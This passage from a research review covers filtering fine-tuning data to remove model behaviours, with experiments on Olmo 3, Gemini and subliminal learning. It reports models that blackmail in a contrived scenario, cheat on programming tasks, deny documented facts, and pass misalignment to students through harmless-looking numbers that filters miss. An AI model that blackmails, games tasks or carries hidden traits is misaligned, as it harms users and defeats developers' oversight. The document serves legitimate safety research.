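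Influence scores also depend on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on advice about cars, and sometimes negative on career and education advice. Deleting examples using another model's scores still had some effect, but usually less. A developer who saves money by scoring the data with a smaller model will therefore probably get a weaker filter.

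### How a cleaning rule overfits

A cleaning rule overfits when it matches the few cases it came from but fails on others. Suppose six of the eight reports of reckless financial advice concern cryptocurrency. A classifier trained on them may learn to flag cryptocurrency in general. It would then delete sensible warnings about cryptocurrency and keep an answer that recommends borrowing against a house to bet on horses. A classifier could also learn to flag a word, if all the reported answers contain "guaranteed", or a source, if the bad examples come from one website and the harmless ones from another.

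Epifano found a case of this with a "reckless advisor" direction in a model's activations, extracted using answers from the base model. Adding the direction to the activations made the model's advice more reckless, which suggests that it had captured something real. But it only weakly separated the bad medical examples from the harmless chat ones. A randomly chosen bad example scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 61 or 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. On inspection, high scores went with confident, concrete instructions more than with harm.

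Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with artificial test documents. They had no labelled examples of weapons information, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless documents. The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, given a written definition of harm. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, was 0.96, against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the real data, so they used it as a second step after the small model. Filtering with the small model alone reduced models' performance on questions about weapons, as intended, but models trained on data filtered in both steps did slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

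Applying a rule more strictly can make its errors worse. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) showed this for filters meant to improve pretraining data in general. Gao used a fastText classifier trained to distinguish a curated set of web pages from Common Crawl, a huge unfiltered collection. Documents that resembled the curated set counted as high quality. Gao then trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on text filtered at six strengths, which discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of documents. Every model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering did not reduce the amount of training data.

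Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose with light filtering but fell as the filter became stricter. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. Strict filtering keeps documents that superficially resemble the curated pages, whether or not they are good. To test this, Gao measured how much of the remaining text resembled books, which were rare in the curated set. The share was steady until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined similarly.

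Gao tested only one kind of classifier and warned that the result might not apply to others. The later *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of building training sets, tested several quality filters and found that a fastText classifier performed best. It also tested different reference texts and thresholds. Even a simple classifier can evidently work well, but its developers have to choose its examples and threshold by training models on the filtered data, because the classifier's own accuracy doesn't show how strictly to filter.

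### Tuning the rule to one test

A developer can also overfit by adjusting a rule until it passes a fixed test. Each adjustment gives the rule another chance to pass by luck. If a useless rule has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a developer tries 20 useless versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real versions of a rule resemble each other, so the chance is usually lower, but it still rises with every attempt.

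Epifano's attempt to locate the bad medical examples by attribution failed in this way. Epifano tried to predict how much less likely 71 misaligned answers would become if a group of 685 training examples were absent. To test the predictions, Epifano deleted such groups, retrained the model, and checked whether the groups with the highest total scores had the largest effects. On the ten groups used to develop the method, the best version of the influence formula reached a rank correlation of 0.87. On 20 new groups chosen at random, with every setting fixed, the correlation was −0.05, no better than random scores.

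The ten development groups made the method look better than it was. Six were slices of an earlier gradient-based ranking, so they probably favoured gradient methods. Epifano also tried six settings for the term that makes H invertible. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.87 on the development groups, and Epifano kept the best setting. On the new groups, all six correlations were negative.

The new test was very hard to pass, though, so failing it doesn't prove the scores contained no information. Half of the training examples were bad, so a random group of 685 would nearly always contain between about 318 and 367 bad ones. Groups this similar have similar effects, and retraining with a different random seed also changed the measured effects. Even the true labels, which identify every bad example, reached a correlation of only 0.04. f was also narrow, because 67 of the 71 misaligned answers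 were to a single question about gender roles.

The content judge also did better in a more practical comparison. Epifano took the 685 examples that each method ranked highest, replaced them with corrected answers and retrained. The EM rate fell from 28.5 per cent to 22.3 per cent with the judge's choices, 25.1 per cent with the attribution method's, and 25.7 per cent with 685 examples chosen at random from the whole dataset. The attribution method had selected 159 harmless examples and the judge only one. When a capable model can recognise the bad examples, a content judge is the better starting point.

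The test used to measure the behaviour can also mislead. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* found that a model trained on bad data diluted with harmless examples can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data. If a developer keeps changing a filter until the model passes the standard questions, the result may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on other prompts.

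### How to check a cleaning rule

A sound check uses separate cases for building the rule, setting the threshold and testing the result. The developer looks at the test cases only once, after settling the rule and threshold. Splitting the cases by topic and source is better than splitting them at random, which can put near-copies of the same document in all three groups. For the financial advice, the developer could build the rule on cryptocurrency and loans, set the threshold on pensions, and test it on insurance and gambling. The test should also include harmless documents on the same topics, to show whether the rule flags bad advice or any document on those topics.

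A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty even if the rule makes no errors. A rule that misses 14 per cent of bad documents would still catch all 20 in a test about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer whose rule catches all 20 can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that it misses no more than about 14 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it misses no more than 5 per cent takes 59 cases without an error, and showing that it misses no more than 1 per cent takes 299. These figures assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the bad documents in the data, which is unlikely if the developer found them with the rule itself or a similar one.

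It is hard to collect a fair sample of the bad documents a rule misses when they are rare. In the earlier million-document example, 200 bad documents remained among the 988,220 that the rule kept. Someone reading kept documents at random would have to read about 14,800 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. Searching near the rule's known mistakes, as OpenAI did for images, is much more efficient. Adding a different kind of method can also help, because a judge model and a word list, for example, are likely to miss different documents.

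The developer then has to retrain the model, since sorting the documents well does not guarantee a change in behaviour. They also need to compare each retrained model with one trained after deleting the same number of documents at random. Without that comparison, EK-FAC would have appeared to cut the EM rate by a third in the finance test. Both versions need several training runs. In Epifano's three runs with the attribution method's choices, the EM rate ranged from 23.0 to 26.9 per cent, a wider gap than the average difference between that method and the judge. Using the same seeds for both versions makes the comparison more precise. The questions that measure the behaviour should be new and vary in length, and some should resemble the deleted documents.

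A test of general competence shows whether the rule deleted too much useful material, but multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage. On medical exam questions, Epifano's models all scored within one percentage point of the original model. When a judge scored written answers to medical questions, the original model got 93 out of 100, while models trained on the mixture with bad advice got between 36 and 40. The developer should also compare written answers to ordinary questions, especially on topics where the rule deleted the most.

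## Does removing a small number of examples change the behaviour?

Rosser and Lee ran the test on risky financial advice to prepare for a harder problem. In that test they had added the bad examples themselves, but a developer who dislikes a habit that came from ordinary assistant data has only the scores to identify its sources. They then tried to find and delete the sources of seven such habits, expecting that deleting 5 or 10 per cent of the data would be enough. For six of the seven, this worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random.

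### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after mid-training, before the fine-tuning that makes it an assistant. Repeating the full fine-tuning for every behaviour and method would have cost too much, so they scaled it down. They left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens and drew a 1 per cent sample of Olmo's public fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples, with the same mix of categories as the whole. They then trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on all 32 layers. Such an adapter can change the model much more than Epifano's rank-1 adapter on a single layer, but much less than full fine-tuning can.

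The researchers picked behaviours on which the fine-tuned model differed from the mid-trained one, wrote 100 questions for each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked all 25,000 training examples for each behaviour, using a judge model, a probe, activation differences and EK-FAC. They then deleted the top 10 per cent of a ranking (about 2,500 examples), trained a new adapter on the rest, and asked the questions again. In a second pass, they deleted the top 25 per cent.

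| Behaviour | Typical sign | Did deleting the top 10% beat random deletion? | Did it appear after training on coding problems alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold formatting | Bold text and other markup | No | Yes, but less |
| Both sides | "On the one hand… on the other hand" | No | Yes |
| Ethical frameworks | References to utilitarianism and the like | No, apart from one misleading result | Yes |
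| Liberal lean | More liberal answers on politics | No | Yes |
| China-friendly | Answers closer to the Chinese Communist Party's views | No | Yes |
| Validating feelings | "Your feelings are valid" | No | Yes, but less |
| Refusal | Declining harmful requests and redirecting the user | Yes | No |

Deleting the top 25 per cent generally did no better than random deletion either. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, though, because each score comes from only 100 answers. If a behaviour appears in half of the answers, two identical models can easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance, or somewhat less if they answer the same questions. The results are therefore evidence against a large advantage for targeted deletion, but a modest one is still possible.

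The most surprising case was "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 of the 25,000 training examples (0.2 per cent) combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 (1.2 per cent) contained the word "feeling". A deletion of 2,500 examples is large enough to include all of these, yet the retrained models validated feelings as much as before.

The rankings may have missed some of the 50. The judge model ranked examples by indirect signals, such as deference, hedging and reluctance to disagree, so it may have ranked a timid answer about software above a comforting one about grief. Deleting every example that a word search found would have been a cleaner test of whether the phrase comes from those examples.

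For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively larger shares of the data, following the judge's ranking in one series and choosing at random in the other. The habit weakened at about the same rate in both, and deleting by the judge's ranking never weakened it more than deleting at random. A model fine-tuned on less data has less chance to learn to act as an assistant, whichever examples are removed.

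### A deletion that seemed to work

After Rosser and Lee deleted the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks, the retrained model scored much lower on that behaviour. But the deletion may not have caused the drop, because the new round of fine-tuning had barely turned the model into an assistant, and it scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours.

The mid-trained model's answers often stray from the question. When Rosser and Lee had a judge rate whether each answer was usable as an assistant's reply, 14.5 per cent of the mid-trained model's answers passed, compared with 49 per cent for their own fine-tuned model and 98 per cent for the official Olmo 3 assistant. A model that loses track of a moral dilemma will seldom mention utilitarianism, so the mid-trained model's low score for mentioning it is weak evidence of where the habit came from.

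A random-removal baseline doesn't catch this kind of failure if the randomly filtered models train normally, so the developer also has to check that behaviours the filter didn't target are still there. In this case, checking the other six behaviours was enough to show the problem. It isn't clear whether the deletion or chance caused the poor training run. Repeating the run with new random seeds would help to tell.

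### Training on coding problems alone

Rosser and Lee then trained new adapters on a single category of the data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. If a limited set of examples taught the model to present both sides of an argument, a model that never saw those examples should not do it. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the both-sides habit. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker after this training, and refusal did not increase.

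This helps explain why the rankings failed. A developer could delete every example about politics or emotions, and the model would still learn most of these habits from programming lessons. No ranking can pick out the responsible examples if almost any part of the data has the same effect.

Refusal changed as we would expect if particular examples taught it. Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusal more than deleting random examples did. Rosser and Lee then added the top 25 per cent of examples from these rankings to the coding data and trained again. Refusal came back, and was stronger than in the model that had lost only its top 10 per cent. The two tests support each other because one removes the suspected cause and the other adds it to a model that lacked it. But even here, the deletions involved thousands of examples out of 25,000, which is not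 a small number.

### Bold text

Removing bold formatting from Olmo's training data did not reduce the share of answers containing bold text. Rosser and Lee stripped out the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text, left the words unchanged, and retrained the model. Bold formatting should be the easiest of the seven behaviours to remove, because the developer can find it without a judge or a probe.

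This was closer to replacement than to deletion, since every example stayed in the data with one feature corrected. It is also the least secure result in the post. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of bold. The reader thought the original test had changed only the coding examples, but according to the post, all bold was removed from the training data. If the reader is right, the remaining examples could still have taught the model to use bold.

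The reader also got a higher figure for bold text before fine-tuning, 69 per cent with the questions laid out in the usual chat format. In the original experiment, the figure was 29 per cent before fine-tuning and 96 per cent after it. If the reader's figure is closer to the truth, the model had mostly acquired the habit before fine-tuning began, and cleaning the fine-tuning data could at best remove the rest. But the reader used different questions and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, so it is unclear how much of the bold text a properly cleaned dataset would remove.

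### A rerun from an earlier checkpoint

Rosser and Lee's main reservation about their own work is that deleting an example from the fine-tuning data does not undo what the model learned from similar examples in mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training data contains instructions and worked reasoning. It also includes Tulu 3, an older collection of assistant data that Olmo's developers reused in building the fine-tuning set.

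Rosser and Lee therefore repeated part of the experiment from the model as it was before mid-training. This model gave usable answers only 0.6 per cent of the time and needed four times as much fine-tuning, after which it showed mostly the same behaviours as in the main experiment. They tried targeted deletion on two of these, the both-sides habit and validating feelings. Deletion worked somewhat better than in the main experiment, most noticeably for validating feelings at 10 per cent. Training on a single category of data also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour than it had before.

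Mid-training therefore probably explains part of the original result. The rerun doesn't show how much, because models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, as in the misleading case of the ethical frameworks.

One reader welcomed the experiment as confirmation of what practitioners already knew informally, but called the post's title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mildly misleading. In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers said that he associated data filtering with post-training, and agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. The objection is fair, because the experiment concerns broad habits of an assistant and a fine-tuning set that makes up a tiny part of the model's training data. It did not test filters that keep weapons information out of pretraining.

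The small sample also limits the result. In the full dataset, 0.2 per cent would be about 5,000 examples instead of 50, and a model trained on all the data might learn more about feelings from those examples than from the rest. Nobody has repeated the deletions at that scale.

### Cases where a few examples matter

Some behaviours do depend on a handful of examples, as the predictions about children did in Koh and Liang's hospital data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such cases systematically in image classifiers. They defined the influence of training image i on test image j as

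infl(i, j) = P(j classified correctly | i in the training data) − P(j classified correctly | i left out).

Directly measuring how removing one training image changes a model's behaviour on another image would take many training runs for every image removed. Researchers instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. Every training image was present for some models and absent for others, so they could use the same runs to estimate the effect for every pair of images.

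In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of training and test images in which including the training image raised a model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Pairs with very high influence were usually near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most of the others showed different objects that looked very similar.

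They then deleted all the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000 (about 2 per cent), and retrained the classifier 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 unusual test images that depended on the deleted ones fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent, and nearly all of that drop came from the 888 images.

Most training images have no such special role. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, deleting a random 32 per cent of the training data lowered accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points, because the model could learn most of the same things from the images that remained.

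Feldman and Zhang did not study language models, but the same reasoning should apply to a fact that appears in only two or three documents. If a developer deletes all of them, the model has nowhere else to learn it. A polite turn of phrase is different, because the model can learn it from thousands of unrelated conversations.

Deleting training data is also a good option when a behaviour has one identifiable source, even a large one, such as the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's earlier test.

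Refusal seems to have identifiable sources at other stages of training too. Preference training made Olmo more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. According to Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. The preference dataset has about 260,000 pairs, by Goodfire's count. Goodfire had also studied a similar failure in Olmo 2. After preference training, that model began complying with harmful requests that came with a formatting constraint.

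A plausible reason for the difference is that refusal is a response to a recognisable kind of prompt. Harmful requests are rare among coding problems, so the model learns little about refusing them from the rest of the data, whereas a habit of tone or layout can appear in almost any answer.

### Unlearning influential documents

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a broader ability, social reasoning, to Olmo 3's pretraining data. They sampled 5.68 million documents, sorted them by topic and format, and estimated how much each one influenced the model's answers on four multiple-choice tests. The kinds of documents that influenced answers on SocialIQA, the test of social reasoning, differed from those that influenced answers on the other three. Literature and writing about social life had a positive influence on SocialIQA answers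 and a negative influence on answers to the tests of science and social-science knowledge.

To see whether these documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn them. In each of 24 topics they took the 200 documents with the highest influence on a test, and for comparison 200 random documents from the same topic. At each step, training moved the weights against the direction

g(keep)/‖g(keep)‖ − g(forget)/‖g(forget)‖,

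where g(keep) and g(forget) are the gradients on documents to keep and to forget. Dividing each gradient by its length gives both goals equal weight. Training stopped once the forgotten documents had become as hard for the model to predict as scrambled copies of them had been at the start.

Unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones, from a starting accuracy of 80.3 per cent. On each of the two knowledge tests, the difference was about 0.2 points, which is consistent with no difference. On ARC-Challenge, a test of scientific reasoning, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning the random ones. The scores therefore identified material that mattered for one of the four abilities, and the effect on that ability was modest. A revised version of the paper reports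 that the method also had selective effects in two other open models.

The project's web demonstration of the results, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, describes the random sets as five times larger than the influential ones, while the paper describes them as the same size. This discrepancy matters because larger random sets would make the result for SocialIQA more impressive.

The experiment used unlearning and did not retrain Olmo 3 without the documents, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) presents it as a test of what happens if researchers delete the data behind an ability. Unlearning actively makes the chosen text less probable, and it can damage anything else that depends on the same weights. A model retrained without the 200 documents would still learn from more than a billion others, many of them about people's feelings and motives, so the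 effect on SocialIQA would probably be much smaller than 1.6 points, and perhaps too small to measure. Matlin and colleagues claim only that the chosen regions of the data support the ability, not that any individual document causes it.

### Adding a few examples and removing a few

Adding a small number of examples can give a model a new behaviour, even though removing the same number from a large set does nothing noticeable. The counting model used earlier to compare deletion with replacement shows how both can be true. With ten good examples from earlier training and k bad ones in the fine-tuning data, the chance of a bad answer is

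k/(k + 10).

The first ten bad examples raise the chance of the unwanted behaviour from zero to 50 per cent. The next ten raise it only to 67 per cent, and with 1,000 it reaches 99 per cent. Deleting ten of the 1,000 lowers it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The developer would have to delete 990 to bring it back to 50 per cent.

In this model, adding and deleting the same examples have exactly opposite effects, so there is nothing special about deletion. The behaviour depends on how many similar examples are left. Developers usually notice an unwanted behaviour once it is common, which often means the data contains many sources of it. Epifano likewise found that deleting part of the bad medical advice had little effect.

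Kowal and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset of insecure code and others on only the 10 to 20 per cent of it with the highest influence scores. The full dataset produced "evil" scores of about 1 per cent, while the selected examples produced scores of around 10 per cent. The full dataset also contained the selected examples, but the less influential ones seem to have diluted their effect. Removing a subset that can produce a behaviour by itself may therefore make little difference if the remaining data can also produce that behaviour.

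The same curve shows that even a nearly perfect filter can leave the counting model likely to give a bad answer. If the filter catches 98 per cent of 1,000 bad examples, 20 remain, and the chance of a bad answer is still 67 per cent. Real models may not follow this curve, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises the same concern. It argues that filtering needs high-quality labels, which can be expensive, because a model that learns efficiently might need just a few mislabelled examples to pick up what the developer wanted to exclude.

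## Why can a behaviour survive the deletion of its examples?

The simplest reason is that the filter missed some of the examples. But a behaviour can also survive when a careful search finds almost nothing left to delete. Deletion worked no better than chance on six of the seven habits that Rosser and Lee studied in Olmo 3, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem with Gemini.

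The Google DeepMind team had a good reason to filter Gemini's SFT data. Its paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished models on most safety tests, including one for cheating on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning seemed to add little. The team warned against applying this result to other models, and one reader suggested that Google's safety training during reinforcement learning might just be ineffective.

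When filtering the SFT data often failed, Google DeepMind's team listed the possible reasons. Suppose a model refuses to believe that the year is 2026, and a developer deletes every answer that expresses this doubt. The model might still doubt the date for any of these reasons:

- Milder versions remain in the data. An answer that quietly treats 2024 as the present expresses no doubt, so the filter keeps it, and the model generalises from it to open disbelief.
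- The text carries a hidden signal. Developers often fine-tune one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Statistical patterns in the teacher's text may pass on its traits even when the text is about something else, which is called subliminal learning.
- The model infers a character from all the answers together. If the sort of assistant that would write them would also doubt the date, the model learns to doubt it too. In one version of this idea, the model already knows Gemini's character from pretraining, and answers that identify it as Gemini bring out the rest.
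- The prompts leave the case open. If none of them involves a document from 2026, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. An odd selection of prompts, such as nothing but trick questions, might also make it suspicious, however good the answers are.
- Pretraining fixed the behaviour, so any fine-tuning data would produce an assistant that doubts the date.

### Swapping the teacher's answers

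To narrow these down, the team kept the prompts the same and changed which model answered them. It took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and made four datasets. One kept the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Each of the other three used a single model's answers to all the prompts: Gemini 3.1 Pro's, Kimi K2.5's or GLM 5.1's. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset separately.

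It tested the results for three traits that the normal Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT. For negative emotion, a user repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. For doubt about the date, the model summarised documents dated 2026 across 800 prompts. For blackmail, the model was given an opportunity to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario.

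Blackmail and doubt about the date both appeared when the model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's. Since the starting model and the prompts were identical, the answers must have made the difference. In the Kimi and GLM datasets too, students tended to score higher when their teachers did. Negative emotion, however, hardly depended on the teacher, and fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's own.

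The team then looked for the answers responsible. It picked out 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved role-play. For each group, it either swapped the answers or dropped the prompts, and trained again. The date prompts affected doubt about the date in the same way as the role-play prompts affected blackmail:

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
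|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | No |

Changing the answers to 5 to 7 per cent of the prompts was enough to add or remove a trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. After the deletion, 9,266 of Gemini's answers remained and none mentioned a date, so the model handled dates by generalising from those answers. The team describes this as related behaviour leaking in to fill the gap. Swapping the answers leaves no gap, because the model still trains on 734 answers that mention dates or respond to prompts about them, but these now come from a source that doesn't produce the doubt.

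Swapping also lets a researcher change nearly all the answers without shrinking the dataset, whereas deleting that many examples would leave a small set that the model might overfit.

Blackmail was much easier to produce than doubt about the date. The team took 89 prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. Using Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's to everything else raised the blackmail rate, although these prompts made up less than 1 per cent of the data. Almost every group of Gemini answers that the team tried had some effect on blackmail, but only the date prompts had a disproportionately large effect on doubt about the date.

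These results are preliminary. The team found the groups by guessing which prompts might matter, and it describes one training run for each mixture. The blackmail scores were noisy even when the team mixed the two sets of answers at random. The result for the 89 prompts most needs repeating.

### Which explanations remain

The experiment makes it unlikely that pretraining fixed the blackmail or the doubt about the date, because training on Olmo's answers produced a model without either trait. It's also unlikely that these traits depend on Gemini's usual prompts, because they appeared with Olmo's prompts. Both explanations are still possible for negative emotion.

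The team also counts the results as evidence against a single "Gemini" character, since the three traits responded differently to the same changes. It rejects subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, though later work has weakened that argument. A better argument against subliminal learning is that the effect depended on the subject of the answers. If a hidden signal ran through all of Gemini's text, 734 answers about dates should have produced no more doubt than 734 answers about anything else.

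The remaining explanations are milder versions of the behaviour and a character inferred from the fine-tuning answers. The team couldn't decide between them. It suggests that Gemini's blackmail comes from a general readiness to play a role, which the student picks up from stories and games. It also suggests that doubt about the date comes mainly from answers about dates, though this doubt also fits the rest of Gemini's answers.

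### A replication with open models

An informal replication in July 2026 repeated the blackmail result with publicly available models. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run of a similar scenario, in which company emails revealed an affair that the model could use as leverage. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's answers to 20,000 Olmo prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 per cent. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26 per cent. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which seldom blackmails, reduced the rate to 8.7 per cent. Gemma's answers produced almost no blackmail in two smaller models, so the transfer also depends on the student.

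The replication also tested how far stricter filtering helps. Gemma 3 27B often sounds distressed when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen model trained on its answers became more negative too, even after a judge had removed every answer in which it found any trace of negative emotion. The Qwen model's average score was 0.68 out of 10. Two more passes by the judge nearly doubled the number of deleted answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, a drop that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than that of a model trained on Llama's answers. If milder versions of the behaviour were responsible, they were too mild for the judge to detect.

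Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as negative. Its negativity was therefore not simply a result of identifying as Gemma.

In another test there was almost nothing to delete. Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but a classifier flagged only four of its 20,000 answers to the Olmo prompts as touching on sensitive Chinese topics. A small Llama model trained on the answers left after those four were deleted denied about 35 per cent of such facts, up from 1 per cent before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the figure to about 5 per cent. Adding the same questions with Qwen's answers instead raised it to 48 per cent.

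### Subliminal learning

The best evidence that text can pass on a trait without mentioning it comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
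4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, then ask about its favourite animal.

The student develops a preference for owls. The same procedure worked with other animals and trees, and with computer code in place of numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature*, reports that students trained on numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite.

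A misaligned teacher model could also make its student misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The same happened when the training data was written reasoning about maths problems, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

A content filter detects text that expresses the trait, but a list of numbers doesn't express a love of owls. Cloud and colleagues failed to detect the traits, both with language models and by reading many examples themselves. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53 per cent of the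 time, barely better than guessing.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a simplified version of a theorem by Cloud and colleagues shows why. Let the student start at the weights θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

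Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, imitating the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst not away from them. If the student starts somewhere else, the models' outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the argument no longer holds. Nor does it show that the student will move far enough to acquire the trait.

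### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect through the model's activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which the researchers measured as

v = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral one.

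This shift changes the teacher's answers about animals and also slightly changes the numbers it generates. The student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift. When someone later asks the student about its favourite animal, the shift affects that answer too.

The researchers removed nearly all of the effect on the student by cancelling the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers. Applying the shift without any instruction still produced numbers that passed on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the learned shift removed more than half of the preference, so the shift explains much of the effect but not all of it. It also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to the original model didn't make it favour the animal, and students didn't learn the preference from numbers either.

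The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model. With an adapter of rank 32, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as the training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, close to the original model's 9 per cent. The effect was weaker with very small or very large adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Across models, Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral.

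### Transfer between different models

Google DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning assumes that the teacher and student must share their starting weights. Cloud and colleagues' experiments supported this assumption, because numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Qwen. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. They also found transfer when they trained all the weights, so it doesn't require LoRA.

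The transfer was much weaker between different models. When small Pythia teachers and students had the same starting weights and pretraining, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and their typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of pretraining data differed, only 19 per cent did, with a typical increase of less than one point. Some of the largest transfers between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Different starting weights therefore make subliminal learning a less likely cause of Gemini's traits, but don't rule it out.

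Ordinary answers may pass on more of a teacher model's behaviour than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to put people's safety ahead of a business goal when the two conflicted, and another copy to do the opposite. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Student models from other families learned to solve such problems from these answers, but also picked up some of their teacher's attitude to harm. IBM's Granite 4.1 avoided the harmful option in 52 per cent of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, but in only 28 per cent after learning from the other.

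Much of the difference came from about 2 per cent of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. The words at these positions were often ordinary ones, such as "how", "rather" and "outcome". Ignoring those positions in Granite's training cut the gap between its two versions from 23 to 10 points, while ignoring the same number of random positions did not reduce it. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the effect. The effect was less consistent when a Mistral model was the teacher. Both teachers had also been trained to have strong opposing attitudes, so a typical teacher may pass on less.

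A cautious model might use the word "outcome" more often for reasons related to its caution, so it is hard to say whether this habit is a hidden signal or a very mild version of the behaviour. The difference matters little to a developer if no practical filter can find such words unless the developer already knows what to look for.

### Which remedy fits which cause

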